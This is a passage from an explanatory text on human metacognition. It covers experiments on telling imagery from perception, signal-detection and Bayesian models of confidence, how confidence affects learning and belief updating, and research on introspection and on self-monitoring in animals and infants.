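| Only noise | Stripes | 11.8% | −1.19 |

By this estimate, real stripes added about 0.96 standard deviations to the signal of someone who was already imagining them, roughly twice as much as imagery added to real stripes. If the two effects add up, the average signal for someone who neither saw nor imagined stripes would be 1.63 standard deviations below the threshold, and about 5% of such people would report stripes anyway. The experiments had no such group to test this prediction.

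The figure of 0.45 may overstate the benefit of matching imagery, because the comparison group was imagining something else. In later experiments by the same laboratory, imagining stripes that didn't match the target made people worse at detecting it, so mismatched imagery may account for some of the difference.

The model that Dijkstra and Fleming simulated also doesn't match the size of these effects, though the experiments support the direction of its predictions. They set the threshold equal to the average strength of imagery, so imagery alone should cross it at least half the time, but only about 12% of people reported stripes that weren't there.

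The results for people with generally vivid imagery are harder to explain. If the threshold is fixed, they should say "real" more often, and in the second experiment they did. Those who reported stripes had rated their imagery 2.78 on average over the nine earlier trials, against 2.24 for the others. But in the first experiment, when real stripes matched the imagined ones, those who wrongly said "imagined" had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than the others had (2.48 against 2.11). Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that if someone's mental images are nearly as strong as their percepts, no threshold will separate the two well. That would explain why people with vivid imagery make more mistakes of both kinds, but only if the threshold differs from person to person. People with vivid imagery were also slightly worse at telling left-tilted stripes from right-tilted ones, which may account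 for some of their misses.

### A threshold that depends on expectations

If imagery adds to the signal, Perky's volunteers should have been more likely to notice the pictures on the wall. Dijkstra and Fleming note that her result may have been a fluke of a small sample, but they are more interested in the possibility that the threshold depends on what people expect. Few people in 1910 would have suspected a hidden projector, so their own imagination was the only explanation they had for a picture on the wall. People who are used to screens may need less evidence to decide that a picture is real.

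Their own data suggest that expectations can have a large effect. After the main question, the volunteers spent 40 trials judging the tilt of real stripes in noise, then answered the question about the tenth trial again. In the first experiment, 55% changed their answer, mostly from "imagined" to "real". In the second, 60% did, and 89% of these changes were to "real". So after seeing real stripes in the later task, about 180 people decided that a screen of pure noise had also contained them. By then they were judging a memory, and the researchers did not analyse these answers further.

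It makes sense for a threshold to depend on expectations. Suppose that imagined signals and perceived signals have the same spread, and that their averages are d′ standard deviations apart. The threshold that gives the fewest errors, measured upwards from the average imagined signal, is:

best threshold = d′/2 + ln(odds against the thing being real) / d′

With an invented d′ of 2, the best threshold is 1 if the thing is as likely to be real as imagined. If the odds are 100 to 1 against, it rises to about 3.3, and even a real object of average strength, at 2, would fall short. Dijkstra makes a similar point in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. Someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly still won't think it is there, because they know that pink elephants don't exist. (A real elephant in daylight would produce a signal far above any such threshold.)

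The odds in the formula come from a model of the world, but d′ has to come from a self-model, because it describes how much fainter one's own images are than one's percepts. Someone who overestimated this difference would put the threshold in the wrong place even if they had the right odds for elephants.

### Looking for the mixed signal in the brain

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for such a signal with a brain scanner. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, 26 people took part. They looked for faint diagonal stripes in noise while imagining stripes of the same or the other tilt. Real stripes were present half the time. Each person did many trials, so everyone knew that real stripes might appear. They still reported stripes more often when imagining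 the tilt they were looking for, even when the screen showed only noise.

The fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces, was more active when people reported stripes, whether or not the stripes were real. Its activity reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and its fluctuations predicted the trials on which a person would confuse the two. Activity in a network of frontal regions instead followed the yes-or-no answer. The researchers suggest that the fusiform gyrus supplies a graded signal and that the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the frontal lobe, compares it with a threshold. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) also describes higher regions as monitoring the signal in the fusiform gyrus.

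A scan can't show that this activity causes the judgement. Deciding that the stripes are real might increase activity in the fusiform gyrus, since signals also travel back from frontal regions to visual ones. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her team plans to stimulate the gyrus and see whether this makes things seem more or less real, which would be a much stronger test.

Other evidence for the frontal part is thin. Dijkstra and Fleming had earlier reanalysed scans of 35 people and found that the anterior insula and two other frontal regions tracked both the vividness of mental images and the visibility of real pictures. A program trained to distinguish high from low vividness using one of these regions could also distinguish high from low visibility, and the reverse, but it was right only 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For memories, Lavallé and colleagues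 combined nine studies with 172 people. Few regions passed a strict statistical test. Part of the cerebellum and the front of the right medial prefrontal cortex were among those that passed a looser test, but the insula was not. It is therefore unclear whether the brain has a single system for judging both memories and current experiences.

If the threshold account is right, a hallucination could arise because the internal signal is too strong or because the threshold is too low. Dijkstra suspects that the threshold is at fault in schizophrenia, because other researchers have found abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and the insula. Scientific American also describes a 2016 study in which healthy volunteers listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those prone to hallucinations were more likely to report a voice, whether or not there was one. Either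 fault would produce this result. The neuroscientist Lars Muckli suggests testing whether people who hallucinate make false reports at different levels of imagery from other people, which could help to distinguish the two faults.

None of Dijkstra's experiments studied people with hallucinations. The stripes in the noise were so faint that people could barely see them even when they were real, so a small contribution from imagery could change the answer. A hallucinated stranger in the kitchen may have a face and clothes, and may stay in view in good light, where a real person would be easy to see. The experiments don't show that imagery can become strong enough to produce such an experience. The other senses also matter in ordinary life, as the neuroscientist Thomas Pace pointed out to Live Science. People could usually hear and touch a real stranger.

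### Seeming real and being believed

Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome and lucid dreamers can have experiences that seem real while knowing that they aren't. A single threshold can't describe these people, because it gives only one answer, real or imagined. An account of them needs two judgements, one about how the thing seems and another about whether to believe it.

*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* tested whether ordinary people have this kind of insight into the effects of their own imagery. Its two experiments had 102 and 111 volunteers. Before each block of trials, they learned which stripes to look for and whether to imagine the same stripes, the other stripes or nothing. On every trial, they said whether stripes had been on the screen and how confident they were.

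Imagining the same stripes lowered participants' criterion for saying yes, from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, but did not make them more sensitive. This would happen if imagery added the same amount of signal to every trial, with or without real stripes. It would also happen if participants simply became more willing to say yes, so the researchers used confidence to help decide between the two explanations.

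Someone who knows that imagining stripes makes them say yes too easily should trust their yes answers less in those blocks and their no answers more. But the volunteers' confidence didn't clearly change in the first experiment, and in the second they were slightly more confident in their yes answers, at 53.9 against 51.2 when they imagined nothing. The researchers also fitted a model to estimate how much evidence people needed before they became highly confident. In both experiments, this level moved with the criterion, as if imagined evidence counted the same as evidence from the screen. The margins of error rule out full insight into the effect of imagining, but people may have had a little.

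But when the researchers asked afterwards, people did know about the effect. Their average rating was 68, on a scale where 50 meant that imagining the same stripes had made no difference and 100 meant that it had made them much more likely to report stripes. However, people who believed the effect was larger hadn't reliably shown a larger one, and people's beliefs were unrelated to their confidence during the task.

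This differs from the blind spot, where people have no sign that their vision is unreliable. Here participants knew throughout each block what they were imagining, and by the end they could say how it affected them. They may have worked this out only when asked, as people may do when they say they guessed too few dots. Or they may have known it all along and not used it, because they were asked only whether there had been stripes on the screen. Some may have taken this as a question about what they saw, and others about what they believed.

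In a study by Mihali and colleagues, volunteers first learned how a visual illusion worked. They then reported what they saw in some blocks of trials and what they believed was on the screen in others. The illusion still affected what they reported seeing, but they accounted for it when reporting what they believed. In both cases, their confidence followed the answer they were giving.

So a self-model can correct a belief without changing the percept, at least when the person knows how the percept arises and has a reason to use that knowledge. It is less clear whether a self-model can act earlier and change how real something seems. The volunteers who changed their minds after practising with real stripes may have remembered the experience just as before and revised only their belief about it. The distinction matters to theorists who think the brain's judgement of what is real helps make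 a percept conscious. But correcting the belief alone is enough to change what a person does. A patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome who sees a stranger in an armchair can conclude that the chair is empty and sit in it, while still seeing the stranger.

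## Confidence and the updating of beliefs

The patient who knows that the armchair is empty can ignore the percept altogether. Most percepts should get some weight, though, and how much depends on how noisy they are. People have to estimate this noise, and a wrong estimate affects both what they believe and how confident they are.

### The cost of misjudging one's own noise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person steps outside and judges by feel how much warmer it is than yesterday. They know that the change from one day to the next averages zero, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 degrees). Their sense of temperature adds noise, also with a variance of 4. This morning feels 6 degrees warmer. If the changes and the noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

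w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

estimate = prior mean + w × (reading − prior mean)

Here w is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, so the best estimate is 3 degrees. The expected squared error, w times the noise variance, is 2.

Now suppose the person believes that their noise variance is only 1. They give the reading a weight of 0.8, conclude that it is 4.8 degrees warmer, and expect a squared error of 0.8. Their real average error is:

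(1 − 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.72

The first term arises because they discount real changes in temperature, and the second because they let noise into the estimate. The table also includes a person who makes the opposite mistake.

| Believed noise variance (really 4) | Estimate after a reading of 6 | Squared error they expect | Real average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.72 |
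| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.72 |

Both mistaken people do equally badly, but one is far too sure and the other is not sure enough. The last column averages over all mornings, but on mornings that feel 6 degrees warmer, the overconfident person's squared error averages 5.24, because readings that extreme usually contain a lot of noise.

With more evidence, an overconfident person's estimates improve, but they remain overconfident. With 20 independent readings of the same morning, their average squared error falls to 0.196, almost as low as the 0.190 of someone who knows how noisy their own readings are. But the overconfident person expects an error of 0.049, about a quarter of the real figure.

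Over many mornings, they could notice that their readings have a variance of 8 rather than the expected 4 + 1 = 5. As with the cat and the camera, they can't tell from this whether they are wrong about the world or about themselves. If they decide that the weather is more changeable than they thought, with a variance of 7, they will trust their readings even more (w = 0.875), and their average squared error will rise to about 3.1.

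People take their own uncertainty into account to some extent. Fleming describes experiments in which people combined information from two senses and gave more weight to the less noisy one, in roughly the proportions given by Bayes' rule. Perception could do this without any judgement about oneself, so a 2022 study by Geurts and colleagues is more relevant to confidence. Volunteers in a brain scanner estimated the tilt of striped patterns and said how sure they were. A computer program used activity in their visual cortex to estimate how uncertain the brain's representation of the tilt was. The volunteers were less confident when this estimate was higher, even if the pattern was the same.

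### Separating sensitivity from bias

To measure how good people's confidence is, researchers have to separate metacognitive sensitivity from *metacognitive bias*, a tendency to be more or less confident overall. If someone added 10 points to every confidence rating, their bias would change but their sensitivity would not, because they would still rate their right answers above their wrong ones just as often.

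A common measure of sensitivity, the area under the *type 2 ROC curve*, depends only on this ranking. It is the probability that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The area tends to be larger on easier tasks, which makes it hard to compare people who differ in skill. In 2012 Maniscalco and Lau proposed a correction called meta-d′, which is the d′ that an observer who followed signal detection theory exactly would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers call the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ *metacognitive efficiency*. If someone's d′ is 2 and their meta-d′ is 1.5, their efficiency is 0.75, and their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with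 a d′ of 1.5. Fleming notes that several researchers have since questioned whether this ratio is independent of bias and task performance.

In standard signal detection theory, the ratio of metacognitive sensitivity to task sensitivity (meta-d′/d′) can't exceed 1, because the decision and the confidence draw on the same evidence. Yet ratios above 1 are common. *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) proposes a model that allows them.

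### Judging one's own answer like someone else's

Fleming and Daw propose that a person judges their own decisions as they would judge someone else's, using one sample of evidence for the decision and a separate but correlated sample for their confidence in it. In the two-person case, an actor watches dots drift left or right and says which way they are going. A rater watches the same dots, hears the answer and judges how likely it is to be correct. Their evidence is correlated because they see the same display, but it isn't identical because each person's evidence has its own noise.

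Let d be the true direction, with −1 for left and 1 for right. The actor's evidence, X_act, and the rater's evidence, X_conf, both have an average of d. Their noise has standard deviations σ_act and σ_conf and a correlation of ρ. The answer, a, is "right" if X_act is above zero. The rater has no access to X_act, and so has to judge the direction from X_conf and the answer:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

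Confidence is the probability this formula gives to the chosen direction. The first term on the right is how strongly the rater's own evidence supports d. The second is the chance that the actor would have given this answer if d were the true direction. To calculate the second term, the rater needs beliefs about both noise levels and their correlation, and these beliefs are a self-model.

As an example, let both standard deviations be 1 and the correlation 0.6. The actor is then correct 84% of the time. The table shows the rater's conclusions after the actor answers "right".

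| Rater's evidence (X_conf) | Probability of rightward motion from this evidence alone | Confidence after allowing for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% |

In the middle row, the rater's evidence favours neither direction, but the actor is usually right, so confidence is still 69%. In the last row, confidence is below 50%, so the person thinks they have probably made a mistake. With these settings, that happens after about 30% of wrong answers and only 3% of right ones.

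People who respond under time pressure often notice their mistakes straight away. A *first-order* model, in which the decision and the confidence share one sample of evidence, can't explain this. In a choice between two directions, the model's confidence never falls below 50%, because the person would have given the other answer if the evidence had favoured it. *Post-decisional* models explain how people notice mistakes by including evidence that arrives, or that the brain finishes processing, after the answer.

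In the second-order model, confidence can be worse than the decision if X_conf is very noisy, or better if X_conf is less noisy than X_act, which produces efficiency ratios above 1. Raising the correlation between X_act and X_conf makes errors harder to detect, because the rater's evidence is then more likely to be wrong when the actor's is.

The model also makes the unusual prediction that if a person's answer contains information their confidence would otherwise lack, they should judge their own accuracy better after answering than before. Siedlecka and colleagues (2016) had people decide whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better in people who answered first than in people who saw the word and rated their confidence before answering. The model also predicts a difference in the overall level of confidence,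 but the groups did not differ reliably. Answering takes time, though, and people may have kept thinking about the word, so the advantage of answering first doesn't rule out a post-decisional model.

Fleming and other colleagues changed the information from the action more directly, by applying magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. When the pulses favoured a movement other than the one the person made, confidence in correct answers fell, although accuracy did not change.

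Mistaken beliefs about noise cause bias in this model, as they did for the person judging the temperature. Fleming and Daw simulated observers with the same real noise but different beliefs about it. Mistaken beliefs alone made the observers systematically over- or underconfident.

### How rival models fare

The second-order model was influential for years before anyone fitted it to real data. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, believe that they were the first to do so, as part of a comparison of 14 models. They used three existing data sets with a great many trials per person:

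- 59 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or Os (3,500 trials each).
- 20 people judged the tilt of stripes at three levels of contrast (2,800 trials each).
- 45 people judged the direction of moving dots at eight levels of difficulty (1,600 trials each).

The main score rewarded a close fit to people's answers and confidence ratings and penalized each adjustable parameter. The table gives the ranks of six of the models. The researchers could fit only 12 of the 14 models to the letters data, because the other two need data with more than one level of difficulty.

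| How confidence arises | Letters | Stripes | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same evidence as the decision, with no extra noise | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| From that evidence, with extra noise that is larger at high confidence | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| From that evidence divided by a noisy estimate of one's own uncertainty | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Only from evidence for the chosen answer | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| From the evidence plus the visibility of the stimulus | – | 4 | 2 |
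| From a second, correlated sample (Fleming and Daw) | 3 | 13 | 12 |

No model did best throughout. Of the models tested on both stripes and dots, the visibility model was the most consistent, and the best model's lead over it was not statistically reliable in either case. The results with dots show why visibility might matter. People became more confident in their wrong answers as the motion became clearer. Under most of the models, they should have become less confident, because strong motion seldom leaves much evidence for the wrong direction. They may have relied on a rule such as "I could see it well, so I'm probably right", which works on average but misleads them when they have made a mistake.

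Shekhar and Rahnev then combined the visibility model with the extra noise of the model that had won on letters and stripes. The combination came first on the dots and a close second on the stripes. But they designed it after seeing how the other models had done on the same data, so it still needs a test on new data. In another of their analyses, which allows different people to follow different models, the model that uses only evidence for the chosen answer did slightly better on the dots.

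People seem to differ, since the extra noise significantly improved the fit for about half of them and plain signal detection theory was sufficient for the rest. Low metacognitive efficiency can also have more than one cause. A simulated observer that ignored all evidence against its chosen answer had a ratio of about 0.5, even though its self-monitoring had no noise.

The second-order model's low ranks count against it, but they may not count against the idea of a second sample. A simpler model that also computes confidence by Bayes' rule, but from a single sample, came last on both stripes and dots. Another model has two correlated samples and no Bayesian calculation, and it came second on the stripes. The problem may therefore lie in the calculation. (The researchers' simulations suggest some caution, because data generated by the two-sample model often looked like the work of a different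 one.)

The order of the responses may also have mattered. In the letter experiment, people answered first and then rated their confidence, and the second-order model came third. In the other two experiments, people did both with a single click, so they had no earlier action to learn from. The letter experiment also had only one level of difficulty, so we can't tell from the data which difference was responsible. The second-order model's most distinctive quantity, the correlation between the samples, was hard to estimate in all three experiments, even from simulated data with a known true value.

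### Deciding what a mistake means

Confidence affects what people learn from their mistakes. Suppose someone presses the left button because the dots seem to move left, and hears that this was wrong. Either they misjudged the dots or the buttons have swapped meanings, which they think has a 10% chance of having happened. If they were 95% sure of the direction, then:

P(swapped | error) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

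If they were only 60% sure, the probability is about 14%. The first person should probably switch buttons, and the second should look more carefully next time. An overconfident person who is actually right 60% of the time will keep abandoning a correct rule.

Purcell and Kiani (2016) studied decisions of this kind. As Fleming describes their experiment, people combined evidence from several trials about how accurate they should have been, and changed strategy when they had reason to blame their errors on the task rather than on themselves.

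Confidence might even take the place of feedback. Guggenmos and colleagues (2016) proposed that people can improve at a visual task without being told whether they are right, by using their own confidence as a reward. In a simple version of this idea, the teaching signal is:

signal = confidence on this trial − usual confidence

A person who usually feels 70% sure and now feels 90% sure gets a signal of +0.2, which strengthens the way of looking that led to the decision. If they feel only 50% sure, the signal is −0.2 and weakens that way of looking. The study linked this learning to activity in the brain's reward system.

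This kind of learning depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy. If people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, the signal will on average strengthen good habits. But someone who trusts the stripes their brain fills in at the blind spot would get a positive signal for choosing them and learn to make the same mistake more often.

### Evidence that arrives after a confident decision

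A confident decision should be harder to overturn, but it shouldn't make new evidence count for less. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the dots moved left, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees new evidence that favours one direction by 3 to 1. The odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%, if the evidence favours left, and fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, if it favours right. The person still believes "left" in both cases, but the evidence has changed the odds by a factor of three.

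In a 2020 study by Rollwage and colleagues, volunteers judged the direction of moving dots, then saw more dots and could revise their answer, while the researchers recorded magnetic signals from their brains. After confident decisions, the signals showed stronger processing of evidence that agreed with the decision, and little or no processing of evidence that disagreed. This would make confident people slow to correct their mistakes, even when the new evidence is good.

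People still take some account of contrary evidence. In a 2018 experiment by Fleming and colleagues, stronger motion shown after the decision widened the gap between people's confidence in right and wrong answers.

Confidence can also reasonably affect how much someone trusts a source in future. Suppose a person who is 90% sure of "left" consults a source that is equally likely to be good (right 75% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If the source agrees, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 58%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 38%. These updates are correct if the 90% is justified. If it isn't, the person will come to distrust good sources for disagreeing, and those sources could include their own senses.

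Fleming also cites studies that link differences in metacognitive efficiency to how dogmatic people are about politics and climate change. These correlations don't show that poor metacognition makes people dogmatic.

### From single decisions to beliefs about ability

Besides confidence in single decisions, people have lasting beliefs about their abilities, such as "I'm bad with faces". These beliefs influence which tasks they attempt and when they ask for help. Fleming treats such a belief as a prior, which people use before they have any experience of a task and revise as they gain it.

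Rouault and colleagues (2019) investigated where these revisions come from. They occasionally asked people doing a visual task to rate their overall performance, and these ratings reflected how confident people had felt in individual decisions during the preceding block. In later work with brain scans, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus appeared to combine this momentary confidence over longer periods.

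Biased confidence in individual decisions can create a false belief about ability. Suppose a person's initial belief about their ability carries the same weight as four past attempts, two of them successful. They make ten decisions with an average confidence of 80%, and count these as eight successes and two failures. Their new estimate of their ability is (2 + 8) / (4 + 10), or 71%. If they got only six right, knowing the results would have given them an estimate of 57%.

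Beliefs also influence confidence. Marcke and colleagues (2022) gave people false scores that compared them with other participants. The scores changed how confident people were in later decisions, but not their accuracy or speed.

Together, the two effects form a loop that could make a false belief slow to change. For example, someone might be right 75% of the time but believe that their success rate is 50%. If their confidence is an even mixture of this belief and an accurate reading of the evidence, it will average 62.5%. If they move their belief a tenth of the way towards their average confidence after each block, it will rise by 1.25 points after the first block, compared with 2.5 points if their confidence came from the evidence alone. The belief still improves, but at half the speed. This loop might be one reason why bias is more stable than metacognitive efficiency across tasks and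 testing sessions, though nobody has shown that it is.

### Whether people can improve

A person could escape the loop by checking their confidence against the facts, and some people seem to want to. In *Adaptive Curiosity About Metacognitive Ability* (2025), Recht, Li and colleagues gave volunteers a choice of feedback. On each trial, people looked at 20 small striped patches for two seconds and turned a line to match the patches' average tilt. More accurate settings earned more points. After every two trials, they chose which of the two responses should count towards their score, so they had to judge which was better. They could then choose to see the points for one of the responses, learn whether they had kept the better one, or get no feedback.

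Across three experiments with 105 people, many preferred to find out whether they had kept the better response, although this didn't tell them how many points they had won. In some conditions, they asked for this information more often when their judgement was likely to be wrong. The second experiment, however, found an effect of how difficult the two trials were, but none of whether the judgement was correct. Recht and colleagues suggest that people want to refine their self-model, but some may have just wanted to know whether they had thrown away the better score.

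Carpenter and colleagues (2019) gave people feedback designed to improve their confidence judgments over about two weeks. Their metacognitive efficiency rose on the task they had practised and showed signs of improving on other tasks, which suggests that they had learned something general about judging themselves.

But according to Fleming, later work by Rouy and colleagues (2022) found that the incentives in the training had mainly changed how people used the confidence scale. Suppose someone privately feels more sure of some answers than others but presses "4" on a four-point scale whenever they feel more than 50% sure. Nearly all their ratings will be the same, and their measured sensitivity will be close to chance. If rewards lead them to use the whole scale, their measured sensitivity will rise even though their private confidence is no better than before.

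Learning to report confidence more clearly would still help a team that pools its members' judgements. It would do less for a person working alone, who has to use their private confidence to decide whether to look again.

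## Models of one's own thinking: how they are acquired and how accurate they are

Besides being more or less confident that an answer is right, people have beliefs about what they think, what they want and why they chose as they did. These beliefs are a model of their own thinking. Experiments on how people explain their choices have given psychologists reasons to doubt the traditional view that this knowledge comes from *introspection*, a way of observing one's own mind that nobody else can share.

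### Interpreting oneself

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

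Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about why anyone would make them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, volunteers judged a job applicant from her file and then said how much each fact about her had influenced them. Other people, who had only a short description of the task, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The two groups gave almost the same answers. These answers did not match the facts' real effects on the volunteers' judgments, except for judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

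People will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph, then asked why the volunteer had chosen it. Volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

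The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains such errors by proposing that people understand their own minds with the same faculty they use to understand others. This faculty receives what a person sees, hears, feels and imagines, including their inner speech, but it can't observe beliefs or decisions directly. Someone who silently says "time to go" has to interpret this as a decision to leave. The interpretation happens so quickly that it feels like direct knowledge. It is usually right, because people have much more evidence about themselves than about anyone else.

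The psychologist Alison Gopnik reached a similar view from work with children. In an experiment she published with Janet Astington in 1988, children looked into a sweets box and found pencils. Many three-year-olds then said that another child who hadn't looked inside would expect pencils, and that they had expected pencils themselves, though moments earlier they had expected sweets. In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of tasks like this and found that children did about equally well on questions about their own beliefs and other people's. If children knew their own beliefs directly, the questions about themselves should have been easier. However, these questions were about a belief the child no longer had, so children might know their present beliefs directly but forget past ones.

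In the experiments with adults, researchers deliberately chose influences that people would be unlikely to notice. The results therefore show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary choices, between options that differ in several ways, such as flats with different rents, sizes and locations. They used computational models to estimate from people's choices how they had weighed the features, then compared the estimates with people's own reports of how they had weighed them. The reports were accurate on the whole, perhaps because people deliberately consider a flat's rent when choosing, but not a stocking's position on a table.

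People could accurately report what mattered in their choices even if Carruthers is right, because they could remember what they chose and infer their reasons from that. A stronger test is whether people know more about their own choices than a well-informed observer does. Mazor and colleagues made a similar comparison between people's predictions about their own visual searches and other people's search times. In work on visual biases, people sensed the direction of their own errors from trial to trial, which also suggests that they have some information about themselves that general beliefs can't supply.

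### Monitoring without a concept of mind

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that the most basic kind of metacognition requires no concept of a mind. If so, a creature without that concept could still have some self-knowledge, and self-knowledge would not always depend on interpreting a mind. Proust describes this basic metacognition as a practical skill for controlling one's own mental activity that relies on cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Someone deciding whether to jump across a stream can sense that it is too wide without knowing anything about muscles. Similarly, she argues, an animal could sense that it is likely to fail a memory test without knowing what a memory is.

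In 2001, Robert Hampton tested whether two rhesus monkeys could tell if they remembered a picture. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then on most trials chose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, they usually declined. They had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have relied on how hard the test looked.

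Suppose a pellet is worth 60% as much to the monkey as a peanut. The monkey should then take the test whenever its chance of being right is above 60%. It needs a signal that rises with this chance, such as the strength of the memory, but it doesn't need to know what the signal represents.

Rats can express confidence by how long they wait. In one common design, a rat that has chosen correctly gets a reward after an unpredictable delay, and a rat that has chosen wrongly gets nothing. If p is the rat's initial confidence, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of τ, then the odds that it was right after t seconds without a reward are:

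odds = p / (1 − p) × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose τ is 2 seconds and the rat gives up when the odds are even. It should then wait about 4.4 seconds if it was 90% sure at first, and about 0.8 seconds if it was 60% sure.

Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, describe a 2020 study by Masset and colleagues that used waiting time to measure rats' confidence in their decisions. Some decisions were about smells and others about sounds. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the rats' confidence in both kinds of decision. So the rats' waiting probably did not depend only on separate rules about particular smells and sounds.

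Human infants also act on their own uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment by Louise Goupil and colleagues, 20-month-olds pointed to where they thought a toy was hidden. Some had learned that they could look to a parent for help. These infants asked more often when they couldn't know the answer, and they made fewer mistakes than infants who had no way to ask. Most children can't pass the test with the sweets box until about two years later.

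Carruthers doesn't accept that these behaviours are metacognitive. A weak memory could make a monkey decline a test without the monkey representing anything about its memory, just as a faint smell could make it stop searching for food. This is partly a dispute about the word "metacognitive", because Proust agrees that the monkey has no concept of memory. But there is also a factual question about whether people's spoken judgements of their own minds grow out of this kind of monitoring or come from the faculty for understanding others.

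Toby Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues (2021) compared explicit judgements of confidence with a task of the kind researchers give to animals. Autistic children and adolescents, who often find it harder to work out what others think, were less accurate than non-autistic participants in the explicit task but not in the animal-style task. In another experiment, adults did the tasks while also thinking about someone else's mind. This made their explicit judgements less accurate but again did not affect the animal-style task. Further experiments suggested that not every distraction has this effect.

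These results support Carruthers on explicit judgements, which seem to share resources with understanding other people. They also support Proust's claim that a simpler kind of control can work without those resources. Explicit judgements could still use the simpler signals as evidence. For example, Friedemann and colleagues cite research showing that the feeling of knowing an answer depends partly on how familiar the question seems.

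Friedemann and colleagues also describe people responding more cautiously after a mistake, even when they are unaware of having made one. They link this kind of monitoring to an area in the middle of the frontal lobes, and explicit judgements to areas further forward and to the side. They caution that other researchers have yet to fully replicate these proposed divisions.

Brain damage can also affect one kind of self-judgement and spare another. In a 2014 study, patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging their own perception but no worse at judging their own memory. This would be surprising if a single faculty made both kinds of judgement, though one faculty could use separate evidence for perception and memory.

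### Learning from other people

Even if infants can monitor their own uncertainty, they have to learn to describe it. Cecilia Heyes and colleagues (2020) accept that humans inherit a simpler ability to monitor themselves, but propose that people acquire explicit metacognition largely from others, much as they learn to read. For example, a child who hesitates may hear a parent say "you're not sure, are you?" and learn to connect the words with the feeling. Later, other people's reactions can teach the child when it is reasonable to say "I'm certain".

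Heyes and colleagues think that explicit metacognition spread because it helps people work together. In a 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people looked for a faint visual target and talked to each other whenever they disagreed. The researchers' model assumes that partners share their confidence accurately. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities, the pair's sensitivity is:

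s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Partners in the model share only how sure they are on each trial, not how reliable they are in general. Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.41 together, but a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reaches only about 0.92, which is less than the better person alone. The pairs in the experiment performed much as the model predicts. Similar partners benefited from the discussion, and very unequal partners did worse than their better member.

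This gives people a reason to learn to express confidence well, but it doesn't show that learning to do so improves their self-monitoring. In the training studies by Carpenter and by Rouy, a good part of the improvement may have come from people using the confidence scale differently. Conversations with adults could similarly change how children express confidence without improving their self-monitoring.

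Comparisons between countries offer only modest evidence that culture shapes metacognition. In 2022, Elisa van der Plas and colleagues reported that students in Beijing were somewhat better than students in London at evaluating their own perceptual decisions, but the groups could have differed in ways other than culture.

Children also have to learn that things aren't always what they seem, as the driver must know to avoid braking for a mirage. In the 1980s, John Flavell and colleagues let young children squeeze a sponge that looked like a rock, then asked what it looked like and what it really was. Most four- and five-year-olds could answer both questions, but many three-year-olds said that it looked like a sponge and was a sponge. When three-year-olds saw white milk through a red filter, they often made the opposite mistake and said the milk really was red. Flavell's group found similar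 errors at similar ages in Beijing and the United States, so the differences between those two cultures seem to matter little, although children in both places could have learned the distinction from adults.

Later researchers questioned whether the task measures what children understand. Gedeon Deák and colleagues found that children who failed it also tended to repeat their first answer in other tasks with similar pairs of questions, even when the questions weren't about appearances. Mikkel Hansen and Ellen Markman pointed out that "what does it look like?" can also mean "what do you think it is?", and "a sponge" is a correct answer to that. Three-year-olds did better when the researchers made the meaning clearer.

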